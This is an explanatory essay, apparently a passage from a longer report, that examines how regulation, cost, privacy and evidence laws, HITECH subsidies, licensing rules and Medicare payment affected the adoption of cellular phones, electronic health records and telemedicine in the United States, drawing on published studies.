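After the FCC approved cellular service, the number of subscribers grew by 25–35% a year. AT&T had predicted about one million subscribers by 1999, but there were already 42 million by the end of 1996. Even so, only about 16% of Americans used a cellular phone by then, 13 years after the Chicago launch.

The price of handsets probably explains much of the delay in adopting mobile telephones. The FCC still had some influence, because it had allotted so few frequencies that networks in Los Angeles and New York ran short of capacity in the late 1980s. But most people who could buy a mobile telephone had not yet bought one.

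A year of delayed approval costs consumers more than a year of high prices, because it also shuts out the people who would have paid the most. How much they lose depends on the substitutes available. The FCC and then a federal court kept local telephone companies from offering voicemail for most of the 1980s, and Hausman values that service at about $1.27 billion a year. Customers could still buy an answering machine to receive messages, but people who wanted to make calls while walking down the street had no comparable substitute for a mobile phone.

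Approval in 1973 would probably not have brought mass use forward by ten years. Phones would have cost even more than they did in 1983, and most people would still have waited for the price to fall.

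## Electronic health records, 1991 to 2021

An electronic health record is a computer record of a patient's history, medicines, test results and staff notes, which hospitals and doctors used to keep on paper. The first systems date from the 1970s. In 1991 the Institute of Medicine, a non-profit body that advises the American government, called for health care to give up paper records within ten years. That did not happen, and in April 2004 President George W. Bush created a federal office to spread electronic records nationwide, again within ten years. Ford, Menachemi and Phillips (2006), in *Predicting the Adoption of Electronic Health Records by Physicians*, estimated that under 18% of doctors then used them in their offices.

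State laws affected what a hospital could do with an electronic record and how easily a patient's lawyer could use it in court, but no regulator kept these systems off the market the way the FCC had with cellular telephones. The laws differed between states and changed at different times, so economists could compare hospitals under different rules. In 2009 Congress created a programme to pay hospitals and doctors for adopting electronic records, and their response gives a rough idea of how much of the lag was due to cost.

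### What counted as adoption in 2008

People usually quote adoption figures from two surveys in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Catherine DesRoches and colleagues reported in 2008 that 17% of office-based doctors had at least a basic system, and Ashish Jha and colleagues reported in 2009 that 9% of hospitals did. According to Getz's *Still a Ways to Go*, only 4% of doctors had a comprehensive system, with features such as drug-interaction warnings.

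The 9% figure understates how far hospitals had got. Everson, Rubin and Friedman (2020) explain in *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH* that a hospital counted as having a basic system only if it had all ten required functions working in at least one clinical unit. A hospital with nine functions counted the same as one that kept everything on paper. Even if 90% of hospitals had each function, only 35% would have all ten if the gaps fell at random. Doctors needed only eight functions, so the two surveys do not show that doctors were ahead of hospitals.

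Everson and colleagues went back to the hospital survey and to other data from the same period. The results depend heavily on the definition.

| Measure of hospital adoption in 2008 | Result |
|---|---|
| Had all ten basic functions | 9% |
| Said they had fully installed a record system | 17% |
| Could have had all ten, allowing for errors in survey answers | 30% |
| Had reached at least stage 3 on an industry scale from 0 to 7 | 42% |
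| Average share of the ten functions installed | 58% |
| Said they had at least partly installed a record system | 73% |

Another 28% of hospitals had eight or nine of the ten functions. Doctors' notes and the ordering of medicines by computer usually came last, and both require doctors themselves to type. In 2008, 84% of hospitals recorded patients' basic details electronically, but only 27% had electronic doctors' notes.

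Half of American hospitals had adopted electronic health records some time before 2008 by the loosest measure, but only in about 2013 by the strictest. Both dates came after the Institute of Medicine's deadline, but anyone who attributes the delay to a law has to say which kind of adoption the law delayed.

### Privacy laws and the value of sharing

An electronic record system is worth more to a hospital when more nearby hospitals can send it their patients' files, which economists call a network effect. A law that restricts the sharing of records could therefore discourage a hospital from buying a system, even if it doesn't regulate computers. But such a law might also make patients more willing to accept electronic records by protecting their privacy.

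By 2002 about half the states had privacy laws that restricted hospitals from disclosing medical information without the patient's authorisation. Miller and Tucker (2008), in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, matched these laws to the adoption decisions of 2,910 hospitals. In a plain statistical comparison, hospitals in states with such laws were a little more likely to have adopted electronic records by 2005. But those states were also richer and more populous, and their residents may have differed in ways the data did not capture.

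To get around this, Miller and Tucker used instrumental variables, which are factors that predict whether a state has the law but have no other connection with hospital software. They chose the share of residents who had signed up to the national Do Not Call list, which blocks telephone sales calls, and state bills against Real ID, a federal standard for driving licences. Using only the variation in laws that these factors predicted, they concluded that privacy laws reduced adoption by 24%.

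The estimate is less reliable than its frequent citation suggests. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and another passage of the 2008 draft gives 27%. Both figures also seem to be percentage points rather than percent changes. The model's coefficient of −0.6, applied where about 41% of hospitals had adopted, implies a gap of roughly 23 points, or about 30% adoption with a law and 53% without. An effect that large should be at least partly visible in the plain comparison, unless hospitals in states with laws had other strong reasons to adopt early.

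The instruments are also a problem, because people who dislike sales calls may dislike electronic medical records too, and hospitals in a state with many such people might hold back even if it had no privacy law. Miller and Tucker checked whether privacy laws affected the adoption of intensive-care monitoring software, whose data almost never leave the ward. They found no significant effect, though the estimate was imprecise. This helps to rule out a general hostility to hospital technology in states with privacy laws, but not hostility to electronic records in particular, because a patient who worries about a hospital sharing her history has no reason to object to a heart monitor.

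The evidence on how the laws worked is somewhat better. In states without a privacy law, one hospital's adoption raised the chance that another hospital in the area would adopt by 7.06%. Miller and Tucker could not detect this effect in states with a law. To separate influence between neighbours from causes that neighbours share, they used features of the other hospitals, such as membership of a multi-region chain, since those chains often had old computers that were hard to connect. Both estimates are imprecise, but hospitals' choice of supplier is consistent with them. Hospitals tended to buy compatible systems if others nearby had done so, and this tendency was 32% weaker where a privacy law applied. For one large supplier, Meditech, whose systems mostly worked with each other, it was 67% weaker. Those comparisons also drew on 19 changes in state law after 1996, 15 of which loosened privacy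 protection.

A 2016 study by Idris Adjerid and colleagues examined health information exchanges, the regional networks through which hospitals and doctors share patient records. Privacy rules on their own were associated with fewer exchanges. But among states that offered incentives to build exchanges, only those that also required patients' consent saw a net increase in working exchanges. A clear consent rule may have reassured patients or helped hospitals understand what they could safely share. The study counted exchanges rather than hospitals with record systems, so it does not refute Miller and Tucker's 24% figure, but it does make it hard to argue that privacy law always eliminates the benefit of sharing.

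Together, these studies give decent grounds for thinking that restrictions on disclosure weakened one reason to adopt. How much this affected adoption is much less certain.

### Electronic records as evidence in court

An electronic record stores the time of each entry and the name of whoever made it. With paper, a nurse who missed a check during an emergency could fill in the chart afterwards without anyone knowing. Electronic records can help a hospital prove that its staff followed the rules, but they can also help patients who sue. One lawsuit, over surgery that left a patient quadriplegic, at first concerned the surgeon's competence. It shifted to the anaesthetist after the patient's lawyers obtained the electronic records, because a time-stamp cast doubt on whether the anaesthetist had been present for the whole operation.

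Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology*, asked whether hospitals avoided record systems for this reason. Discovery is the stage before a trial when each side must hand over relevant documents. Lawyers in malpractice cases had often agreed to leave out electronic material because it was expensive to go through and the rules were unclear. Between 1996 and 2007, 13 states adopted rules that explicitly covered electronic documents and generally made them easier to demand.

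The data cover 3,712 hospitals from 1994 to 2007. In an average year, a hospital that had not yet adopted had a 3.3% chance of signing a contract for a record system. Miller and Tucker controlled for permanent differences between states and for national trends, so their estimate reflects changes within a state around the time its discovery rule took effect. They found that such a rule cut the yearly chance of adoption by 1.1 percentage points, or one-third.

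Cutting a hospital's yearly chance of adoption by one-third, from 3.3% to 2.2%, could delay adoption by several years. If the yearly chance stayed constant, half of the hospitals would adopt within about 21 years at 3.3% and about 31 years at 2.2%. The real delay would be shorter than this ten-year difference because the yearly chance normally rises as a technology spreads.

This study has a stronger design than the one on privacy. The discovery rules mostly grew out of lawsuits against financial firms, such as one in which the bank UBS had to pay $29.2 million partly because it had not kept its data properly. Hospitals and their opponents had little to do with the rules. The estimate barely moved when Miller and Tucker controlled for hospital size, staffing and finances, and it disappeared, as it should, when they assigned the rules false start dates. They also found no effect on software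 that produces nothing useful to a malpractice lawyer. The rules deterred small hospitals most and had more effect in states with more malpractice payouts of the kind that electronic records could support.

Still, ten of the 13 rules took effect in 2006 or 2007, which left very little time to observe how hospitals responded. Miller and Tucker got similar results without the 2007 data, but this leaves only eight states with rule changes, five of them from 2006. Some of the rules also had little bearing on hospitals. New York's applied only to the court division that hears commercial disputes, and North Carolina's to one judicial district. If hospitals there reacted anyway, they were either misinformed about the law or reacting to something else.

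Limits on punitive damages and similar reforms, which reduce what a hospital can lose in a lawsuit, had no clear effect on adoption. This also fits poorly with the idea that hospitals feared lawsuits. Perhaps they cared more about the cost of complying than about verdicts. Specialists told Miller and Tucker that hiring computer and forensic experts added 50% to the cost of assembling a legal defence, which a hospital pays even if it wins. There is also no good evidence that electronic records led to more payouts. In a Massachusetts survey that Miller and Tucker cite, 6.1% of doctors with electronic records had a history of paid malpractice claims, compared with 10.8% of those without. The gap was no longer significant after adjusting for speciality, practice size and other differences.

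Rules on evidence seem to have delayed the adoption of medical software, though nobody wrote them with that software in mind. This doesn't make electronic discovery a bad policy, because a time-stamp showing that an anaesthetist was absent is useful to the patient and probably to later patients too.

### A forecast for small practices

Nearly 60% of American doctors worked in practices of ten or fewer, and Ford and colleagues expected these to be the last to adopt. In 2006 they forecast how long it would take, using a model that the marketing scholar Frank Bass had devised for consumer products:

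new adopters in a year = (p + qA) × (1 − A)

Here A is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, and the result is also a share of eventual adopters. The coefficient p measures influences from outside the group, such as advertising or a government campaign, and q measures imitation within it. If p is zero, the formula gives the logistic curve, with q as its slope. Adoption starts quickly when p is high, but starts slowly and then accelerates when q is high.

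Ford and colleagues estimated p and q from surveys taken in 2001, 2002 and 2003, the last of which put adoption in small practices at about 18%. They also made optimistic and conservative versions by shifting the survey figures up and down. In all three versions, adoption levelled off around 2024, at 95%, 90% or 87%, which put the president's goal of universal adoption by 2014 out of reach.

Three data points are very few for a twenty-year forecast, and a curve with two adjustable coefficients would almost certainly fit them. Ford and colleagues acknowledged that the surveys may have overstated adoption, because doctors who used electronic records were more likely to respond and some may have counted their billing software. They also warned that outside pressure could make adoption jump instead of following a smooth curve.

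Ford and colleagues thought professional resistance was part of the problem. Doctors got most of their information about new technology from other doctors, and tended to see outside controls as an attack on their autonomy. A hospital executive in Minnesota reported that doctors often complained, "This computer is making me into a robot practicing cookbook medicine". Ford and colleagues concluded that one-to-one training and a change in medical education would do more than mandates, because they would work through the profession's own networks.

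Doctors also had financial reasons not to adopt electronic records. The practice paid for the system, while much of the saving from better care went to insurers. Several early suppliers had gone out of business, leaving customers with software that nobody maintained. In a survey cited by *How to successfully select and implement electronic health records*, doctors named cost as a top barrier, along with worries about technical support and their own ability to use the software. Many also feared that they would see fewer patients while they learned the new system. Ford and colleagues compared electronic records to electric motors because both required users to reorganise their work before they saw a benefit.

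Comparing practices of different sizes helps separate these causes from the law. The CDC's *Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that in 2011, 29% of doctors working alone had an electronic system, compared with 60% in two-doctor practices, 62% in practices of three to ten and 86% in larger ones. Solo doctors and large groups in the same state are subject to the same privacy law and malpractice courts, so the law cannot easily explain why doctors in large groups were three times as likely to have a system. It could explain part of the gap if compliance costs the same for a practice of any size. A large group can also spread the price of the software over more doctors and employ someone to maintain it. Age matters as well. In a study by DesRoches, reported by the medical news site MDedge, doctors with no plans to adopt were older than average and worked in practices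 averaging 2.3 doctors, compared with 33.4 for early adopters.

### The HITECH subsidy and hospitals

In February 2009 Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act, or HITECH. It offered federal payments to hospitals and doctors that adopted certified record systems and showed that they were making "meaningful use" of them. The payments mattered because they went to the people who had to buy the software. Over the life of the programme, 98% of eligible hospitals took part and received $21.8 billion, according to Everson and colleagues. Among doctors and other office-based providers, 60% took part and received $16.2 billion.

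Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha published the best-known evaluation of the HITECH payments in 2017. Only short-term acute-care hospitals could claim the payments, so other hospitals, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, served as a comparison group. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* reports the figures for 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals. Among eligible hospitals, adoption rose by 3.2 percentage points a year in 2008–10 and by 14.2 points a year in 2011–15. Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly gain rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points between the same periods.

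Annual growth in adoption therefore rose by 11 percentage points among eligible hospitals and by about 3 among ineligible ones. The difference-in-differences, calculated from unrounded figures, is 7.9 points a year, which Adler-Milstein and Jha attribute to HITECH. On this estimate, adoption in eligible hospitals would have risen by 6.3 points a year without the subsidy, instead of 14.2.

A simple example turns these rates into years. Suppose that adoption rises in a straight line from 10% to 80% of hospitals.

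| Assumption | Points gained per year | Years from 10% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Gains stay as they were before the subsidy | 3.2 | 22 |
| Estimated gains after 2010 without the subsidy | 6.3 | 11 |
| Actual gains with the subsidy | 14.2 | 5 |

Anyone who compared the periods before and after would credit HITECH with saving 17 years. The comparison group reduces that to six.

The comparison between eligible and ineligible hospitals may not isolate the effect of the payments. Adler-Milstein and Jha acknowledged that ineligible hospitals had different patients and gave different care, according to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation. They also could not separate the effect of the payments from that of other parts of the Act, such as the regional centres that helped with installation. In addition, eligible hospitals had reached 15% adoption by 2010 and were nearing the steep part of the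 diffusion curve, while ineligible hospitals had barely started.

The difference in starting points matters less than it might. A logistic curve through 9% in 2008 and 15% in 2010 has a slope b of about 0.29 and would have reached about 43% in 2015 without the subsidy. The difference-in-differences implies about 47% (15% plus five years at 6.3 points a year), so the two methods roughly agree despite using different information. *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* reports that actual adoption in 2015 was 83.8%, which leaves a large gap for the subsidy to explain.

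The definition of adoption causes more trouble. These figures use the ten-function threshold, and more than a quarter of hospitals were only one or two functions short of it in 2008. A hospital that added doctors' notes to collect its payment counted as a new adopter, even though most of its system had been running for years. Everson and colleagues show that progress looks much flatter if each function is counted separately. They also point out that some popular accounts changed the definition partway through. One news report showed adoption rising from 9% in 2008 to 72% in 2011, but the second figure counted any certified system. Under the original definition, adoption in 2011 was 28%.

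*Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody, 2015) reached a result much less favorable to the subsidy. Adoption among independent hospitals rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. The paper estimates that without the subsidy, adoption would have reached 67% by 2011 and 77% by 2013, so the subsidy brought the 77% level forward by only two years.

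The subsidy was also expensive, because the government could not tell which hospitals would adopt only if paid. Of every 77 adopters in 2011, 67 would have adopted without the money but could still claim it. Dranove and colleagues put the cost of each additional adoption at $48 million. Adler-Milstein and Jha's results imply a cost of about $12 million. Adoption rose by an extra 7.9 percentage points a year for five years among 4,268 hospitals, which is about 1,700 additional adopters, and the government paid hospitals $20.9 billion through 2015.

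The two estimates probably differ mainly because they measure different things. A starting level of 48% in 2008 implies a far looser definition than the one that gave 9%, and the two-year figure concerns hospitals already well advanced in adoption, in the first year of payments. Most hospitals were going to buy some kind of record system soon, and the subsidy probably brought that forward by about two years. It may have brought forward the full set of functions, including those that required doctors to type, by closer to six. Adler-Milstein and Jha suspected that the programme worked because adoption was already in many hospitals' long-term plans and the money made it a higher priority.

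Hospitals adopted electronic records several times faster once HITECH paid them to, even though Congress did not repeal the state privacy laws or the discovery rules. Those rules had discouraged adoption, as a higher price would have, but had not made it impossible, so a subsidy could outweigh them. A subsidy would not have helped cellular telephones spread before the FCC licensed them.

### The subsidy and doctors

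The payments' effect on doctors is less clear. The share of office-based doctors with any electronic system rose from 51% in 2010 to 78% in 2013, according to federal survey figures in Health Populi (2014), a health-policy blog that attributes much of the increase to HITECH. But more than half of these doctors already had a system when the payments began, and the share would presumably have kept rising without them.

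Stephen Mennemeyer and colleagues tested this with diffusion models from the same family as Ford and colleagues' model. Wyatt (2015), in *HITECH Act did not speed up electronic health record adoption as hoped*, summarises their finding that the payments had a weak effect and doctors adopted mainly by imitation. In these models, "imitation" also covers doctors who were responding to mandates, so the label is a little misleading. Without a comparison group, it is also hard to tell whether adoption was accelerating by itself or because of the subsidy. Still, other studies of outpatient care had also failed to find an effect.

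There are good reasons why the same Act might increase adoption among hospitals but not doctors. Participating doctors received an average of $31,000 each, which had to cover software, training and weeks of slower work. A hospital received millions and already employed people who could install the system. Everson and colleagues speculate that a misleading comparison of adoption rates, 9% for hospitals and 17% for doctors, may have led Congress to favour hospitals. Participation by doctors peaked in 2013 and then fell.

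The forecast by Ford and colleagues was fairly accurate. Small practices did miss the 2014 goal. That year, 53.7% of doctors working alone and 64.9% of those in two-doctor practices used electronic records, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Physician adoption of EHRs up 10%*. *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* reports that adoption rose by 87 percentage points among hospitals and 61 among office-based doctors between 2008 and 2021. Adding these increases to the 2008 figures gives adoption rates in 2021 of about 96% for hospitals and about 78% for office-based doctors.

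The forecast of 87–95% for small practices by 2024 looks a bit high on that evidence, since the 78% also includes large groups. The comparison is rough, because the figures from 2014 onward count only systems that meet federal certification requirements, a stricter test than the surveys behind the forecast used. But Ford and colleagues assumed no new incentives on this scale. If adoption by doctors ended up near or below their forecast even after $16.2 billion of payments, the payments probably did not increase adoption much.

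### What the records delivered

The case for electronic records had rested largely on expected savings. One widely cited estimate, repeated in Miller and Tucker's privacy study, was that widespread adoption could cut annual American health spending of $1.9 trillion by $81 billion. In a 2014 study, the economist Leila Agha examined 2.5 million Medicare admissions at about 3,900 hospitals between 1998 and 2005. She found no sign of savings even five years after a hospital adopted electronic records. Billed charges rose by about 1.3% after adoption, and there was little effect on deaths, readmissions or harmful drug reactions.

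Dranove, Forman and colleagues (2012), in *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum*, studied operating costs at thousands of hospitals between 1996 and 2009. In most places, costs rose at first after hospitals adopted electronic records. They then fell after about three years at hospitals with good access to computing skills, but were still higher after six years at hospitals in less favourable places. Expertise had mattered in the same way for businesses installing complicated internet systems in 2000. This pattern of costs also roughly fits the productivity J-curve, except that some hospitals had not reached the upward part.

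Quality may have followed a similar path. Sunny Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein reported in 2018 that hospitals with more electronic functions at the start of their study had slightly higher death rates, but that death rates fell as the systems matured and as hospitals added functions. Hospitals that were improving for other reasons may also have bought more software, so the study cannot prove that the records saved lives. It does suggest that an evaluation in the first year or two would be too pessimistic.

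Full use of electronic health records took longer than adoption. *Pre-pandemic assessment* tracks a longer list of hospital functions, including decision support, and finds that the average function was present in 36% of hospitals in 2009 and 91% in 2019. The functions for doctors' notes, medicines and consultation requests all rose from below 20% to about 90%. These figures record only whether a hospital had a function. Around 2012, many doctors who owned a system could not use it as intended. *Facilitating Ambulatory Electronic Health Record System Implementation* cites a finding that only 27% of doctors planning to apply for HITECH money had systems that could meet even the first set of requirements.

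Meanwhile, the records created a lot of work. Christine Sinsky and colleagues had observers follow 57 American doctors, and reported in 2016 that for every hour with patients, the doctors spent nearly two on records and other desk work. Some of that paperwork predated computers. But early systems were clumsy, and their designers had meant them mainly for storing information. Payment rules then required doctors to enter more, both to justify the bill and, under HITECH, to prove meaningful use.

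The doctors who had complained about becoming robots had correctly predicted that they would do the typing, and the benefits to them were small or slow to arrive. Their resistance was therefore not only about protecting their autonomy. This makes professional resistance difficult to measure as a separate cause of delay, because adoption figures don't distinguish doctors who reject a bad product for good reasons from those who would reject any product. The burden of typing also created a large market for software that could do it for them, which AI note-taking systems now offer.

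## Telemedicine, 1990s to 2026

Telemedicine, also called telehealth, is medical care at a distance, usually by video or telephone. Some American hospitals were running video consultations in the 1990s, and from 1999 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, paid for a few of them. Two decades later, very few patients saw a doctor this way. Then, in the second quarter of 2020, nearly half of the people in traditional Medicare did. (In traditional Medicare the government pays doctors directly. In the alternative, Medicare Advantage, private insurers run the coverage.)

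When the pandemic hit in March 2020, Medicare began paying for far more remote visits, states started to allow doctors licensed elsewhere to treat their residents, and patients became afraid of waiting rooms. Because these changes happened together, the jump in use doesn't show which mattered most. The effects of payment and licensing are easier to separate in later years, because some states ended their licence waivers in 2021 while Medicare kept paying, and for six weeks in 2025 Medicare stopped paying while licensing stayed the same.

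### The rules before March 2020

In the United States, a doctor generally needs a licence from the state where the patient is during the visit. A patient from New Jersey could drive to Philadelphia and see a psychiatrist licensed only in Pennsylvania. The psychiatrist also needed a New Jersey licence to see the same patient at home by video.

Medicare's payment rules were also narrow, according to KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026). The patient generally had to be in a rural area and travel to an approved site, such as a clinic, for a video visit with a doctor elsewhere. Medicare covered a limited list of services and did not count an ordinary phone call as a visit. In 2024, when Medicare covered telehealth almost anywhere, 26% of urban patients and 19% of rural ones used it. The old rule had therefore limited payment to rural areas, where people turned out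 to use telemedicine less, perhaps because of poor broadband.

Federal drug law was another obstacle because it generally required a doctor to examine a patient in person before prescribing controlled drugs online, including Adderall for attention disorders and Xanax for anxiety.

Hospitals could still buy specialists' advice by video, and many did. *Does Paying the Same Sustain Telehealth?*, a 2026 review of research on payment laws, cites a study that found 53% of emergency departments used telemedicine in 2016. The technology clearly worked by then, but patients at home hardly used it.

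### Use before, during and after the pandemic

In *Association of licensure and relationship requirement waivers*, Koumpias, Fleming and Lin (2024) studied the mental-health visits of about two million privately insured people in three Midwestern metropolitan areas. Telehealth made up 51% of those visits in April 2020, up from the roughly 0.2% that their figures imply for 2019.

The longest official data series on telehealth in Medicare starts in 2020. It comes from the *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026) by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, and covers people who used services under Part B, which pays for doctors' visits.

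| Year | Telehealth users (millions) | Share of Part B patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 14.8 | 48% |
| 2021 | 10.2 | 34% |
| 2022 | 8.5 | 29% |
| 2023 | 7.0 | 25% |
| 2024 | 6.7 | 25% |
| 2025 | 6.4 | 23% |

Telehealth's adoption lag in Medicare was 21 years, measured from the program's first telehealth payments in 1999 to 2020, the first year in which at least a quarter of Part B patients used it.

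These shares count anyone who had at least one telehealth service in the year, so they are a poor measure of how heavily patients use telehealth. The share is lower over a shorter period, at 12.5% for the second quarter of 2025, according to KFF. Telehealth accounts for only about 5% of Medicare outpatient visits, according to *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown* (Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues, 2025). *National Trends in Telehealth Utilization, 2020–2023* reports a similar figure for all American patients, 4.8% of visits in 2023.

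KFF also describes current use as nearly twice the pre-pandemic level, but the true increase was probably much larger. KFF's baseline is the first quarter of 2020, when 6.9% of patients used telehealth, and that quarter includes the last weeks of March, when the switch to telehealth had already begun.

Telehealth use varies widely by specialty. *The volume of outpatient office visits did not increase for specialties* (Lee, Chun and colleagues, 2025) analysed 539 million visits in traditional Medicare. Between January 2021 and June 2024, telehealth made up 44% of behavioural-health visits, 9% of visits in a group made up mostly of primary care, and 5% in a group of mostly surgical specialties. The university's press release attributes the 9% to primary care, but the group also includes kidney specialists, cancer doctors and others. For primary care alone, *Telehealth Use for Primary Care Visits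 Has Stabilized* (Bartelt, Higgs and colleagues, 2026) found a steady 6 to 7% since mid-2023.

Medicare lifted its restrictions for nearly all these specialties at once, so the differences in adoption between them mostly reflect the work itself. A psychiatrist can do most of her job by talking, while a surgeon checking a swollen knee usually has to touch it. Even with no restrictions, telemedicine adoption would probably level off quite low in much of medicine.

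Telemedicine also did not expand doctors' capacity. Lee and colleagues found that total visits, remote and in-person, fell by 18% in behavioural health and 14% in the mostly surgical group. Patients seem to have used telemedicine mainly in place of in-person visits.

### When the licence waivers expired

Almost every state waived its licence requirement for out-of-state doctors early in the pandemic. In *Expiration of State Licensure Waivers and Out-of-State Telemedicine Relationships*, Bressman, Werner and colleagues (2023) compared three states whose waivers expired in mid-2021 (Colorado, Maine and Wisconsin) with five that kept theirs for at least another year. They used insurance claims to find 45,087 patients who had seen an out-of-state clinician at least twice, including at least once by telemedicine, while all eight states had waivers. Then they checked whether each patient saw the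 same clinician again in the year after the three waivers expired.

The odds of another visit were 24% lower in the states without waivers. The corresponding drop in probability is smaller. If half of the patients would otherwise have gone back, 43% did. The odds were 35% lower for patients who lived more than 200 miles from the clinician.

Bressman and colleagues found no such drop when the clinician was licensed in the patient's state, as we would expect if licensing was the cause. But they could identify only 262 such clinician-patient relationships in the three states without waivers, so they could easily have missed a moderate drop.

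The results for different types of visit fit the licensing explanation less well. The odds of a telemedicine visit were only 10% lower, while the odds of an in-person visit were 27% lower. An expired waiver stops a doctor in Boston from treating a patient in Maine by video, but the patient can still drive to Boston. Bressman and colleagues interpret the lower odds of in-person visits as patients giving up on the doctor altogether, which is possible, since someone who can no longer have follow-ups by video might well find a local doctor. But 60% of the doctor-patient relationships in the states without waivers spanned more than 500 miles, compared with 40% in the other states, and statistical adjustment may not have removed every difference of this kind.

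The 10% figure is probably a better guide to the direct effect on telemedicine. It may understate the effect of a rule that everyone obeys, because Bressman and colleagues suspect that many clinicians didn't know the waivers had ended. They also found no drop among mental-health practitioners, who do the most telemedicine.

Koumpias and colleagues studied the start of the licence waivers in three metropolitan areas that straddle state borders, where many patients could easily use a doctor in another state. After the waivers, out-of-state telehealth rose by 0.84 percentage points as a share of all mental-health visits, from a base of 0.05%, which they report as an increase of 1,680%. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.3 to 1.4 points. The share of out-of-state visits that took place remotely rose by an estimated 14 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 27.

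The larger problem is that all five states in the study had waived their licence rules by April 2020, so the estimate is a before-and-after comparison that includes the effects of everything else that changed that spring. The study also reports a 114% fall in the out-of-state share of telehealth, but a share cannot fall by more than 100%.

Koumpias and colleagues did have a comparison group for a different rule, which required a doctor to have an existing relationship with a patient before treating them remotely. Four of the states waived it and Illinois did not. The waiver had no clear effect on out-of-state telehealth as a share of all mental-health visits. The estimate was 1.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.6 to 3.0. Use rose around Chicago and fell around St. Louis and Davenport, Iowa.

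### Compacts and licence recognition

Some states have made permanent changes through the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, which began operating in 2017 to speed up licence applications from doctors in other member states. A doctor still needs a licence for each state but avoids much of the repeated paperwork.

Deyo, Ghosh and Plemmons, in *Access to Care and Physician-Practice Growth after the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact*, followed 145,012 doctors from 2014 to 2020. They report about 3% more out-of-state practices among doctors whose home state joined the compact. The 3% figure is unclear, because their detailed results give 3.15% as the growth in all practices, including those in the home state, and put the out-of-state effect at three to five extra practices per 100 doctors. That effect would be a large proportional increase, since only 2 to 3% of doctors practised in more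 than one state. They advise readers to rely only on the direction and statistical significance of the results. They counted practice addresses, not video visits.

*Permissive Telehealth State Licensure Policies Are Associated with Increased Telehealth Utilization* (Vakkalanka, Young and colleagues, 2025) covers 141 million Medicare outpatient visits from 2018 to 2022. Before the pandemic, the odds of out-of-state telehealth were 2.24 times as high in compact states as elsewhere, while in-state telehealth was about equally common in both. The pandemic data weaken the case that licensing caused this difference, because the odds of out-of-state telehealth were then 26% lower in compact states, and 17% lower in states that had relaxed their licence rules for the emergency.

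Easier licensing seems unlikely to reduce visits with out-of-state doctors, so the states probably differed in other ways. The early members of the compact were mostly rural, and before 2020 Medicare paid for telehealth mainly in rural areas. These states might have had more out-of-state telehealth regardless of their licence laws.

A more radical reform is universal licence recognition, under which a state accepts a suitably qualified doctor's licence from any other state. Oh and Kleiner (2025), in *Does Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition Improve Patient Access?*, compared Idaho, Montana and South Dakota, which adopted it for doctors from 2019 onwards, with eight other states that had joined the compact in the same year. After the reform, more survey respondents had a personal doctor and fewer went without care because of its cost. Doctors did not move to the three states in greater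 numbers, but more of them practised in two or more states, at least in some periods.

Oh and Kleiner also repeated the analysis counting Iowa, Utah and Wyoming as adopters, although these states' recognition laws left out doctors. The effect was no longer significant, which suggests that recognising doctors' licences made the difference. They found no clear effect in another group of states, most of which required incoming doctors to live there.

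This is decent evidence that licensing limits people's access to doctors. However, it comes from three thinly populated states, mostly during the pandemic, and Oh and Kleiner did not measure telehealth separately. Some of the doctors who practised in a second state may have driven there.

### Licensing or payment?

In the first half of 2021, when most of the licensing waivers were still in force, only 5.0% of the 8.4 million telemedicine users in traditional Medicare had a visit with an out-of-state clinician (Mehrotra, Huskamp and colleagues, 2022, *Receipt of Out-of-State Telemedicine Visits*). This gives an idea of how much licensing could have mattered.

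Most of those out-of-state telemedicine visits followed existing patterns of in-person care. People living within 15 miles of a state border accounted for 57% of them, and in 63% the patient had already seen the same clinician in person. Among people within five miles of a border, out-of-state clinicians provided 11.4% of telemedicine visits and 10.5% of in-person visits.

About 95% of telemedicine users saw only clinicians in their own state, who needed no extra licence. State licensing law also allowed those visits in 2019, but hardly any took place. An earlier study cited by Koumpias and colleagues found that the out-of-state share of telehealth visits in Medicare fell from 8% in 2019 to 5% in 2020. The few users in 2019 were mostly rural, so they may have needed distant specialists more. State licensing can directly explain only a small part of the lag before 2020.

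Payment probably explains more. An unplanned test came in October 2025, when Congress failed to pass a budget and Medicare's authority to pay for many telehealth services lapsed. Licensing rules stayed the same and there was no new epidemic. Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues examined records from health systems across the country. In the first 17 days of October, telemedicine's share of visits was 24% lower than in the previous three months for patients in traditional Medicare, and 13% lower for patients in Medicare Advantage, whose private insurers could continue paying. The difference-in-differences is 11 percentage points.

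That probably underestimates the effect of payment. Patients in Medicare Advantage often use the same clinics, some of which may have stopped offering video visits to everyone. The American Telemedicine Association estimated that about 30% of hospitals and health systems halted Medicare telehealth (*Health systems pause Medicare telehealth visits during government shutdown*, Becker's Hospital Review). Medicare also continued to cover mental-health visits, because Congress had already made that coverage permanent. Many clinicians kept offering telehealth in the hope that Congress would pay them later, which it did.

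Even so, a fall of 11 to 24% in all telemedicine is far larger than the likely effect of licensing. If expired waivers cut telemedicine by about 10% among the 5% of patients who used an out-of-state clinician, the total would fall by about 0.5%.

The evidence from state laws on private insurance is more mixed. Payment parity laws make insurers pay as much for a remote visit as for one in person. According to one study in *Does Paying the Same Sustain Telehealth?*, telehealth use at community health centres in April 2021 was 42% in parity states and 29% elsewhere. In a study of cancer patients, telehealth use was 23.3% in states with laws on both coverage and payment and 19.1% in states with neither. But the cancer study found that use was 2.9 percentage points lower in states that restricted care across state lines, so licensing may matter nearly as much as payment for these patients. Cancer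 patients are unusual, since 9.8% of their telemedicine visits in Medicare were out of state, the highest rate for any type of illness.

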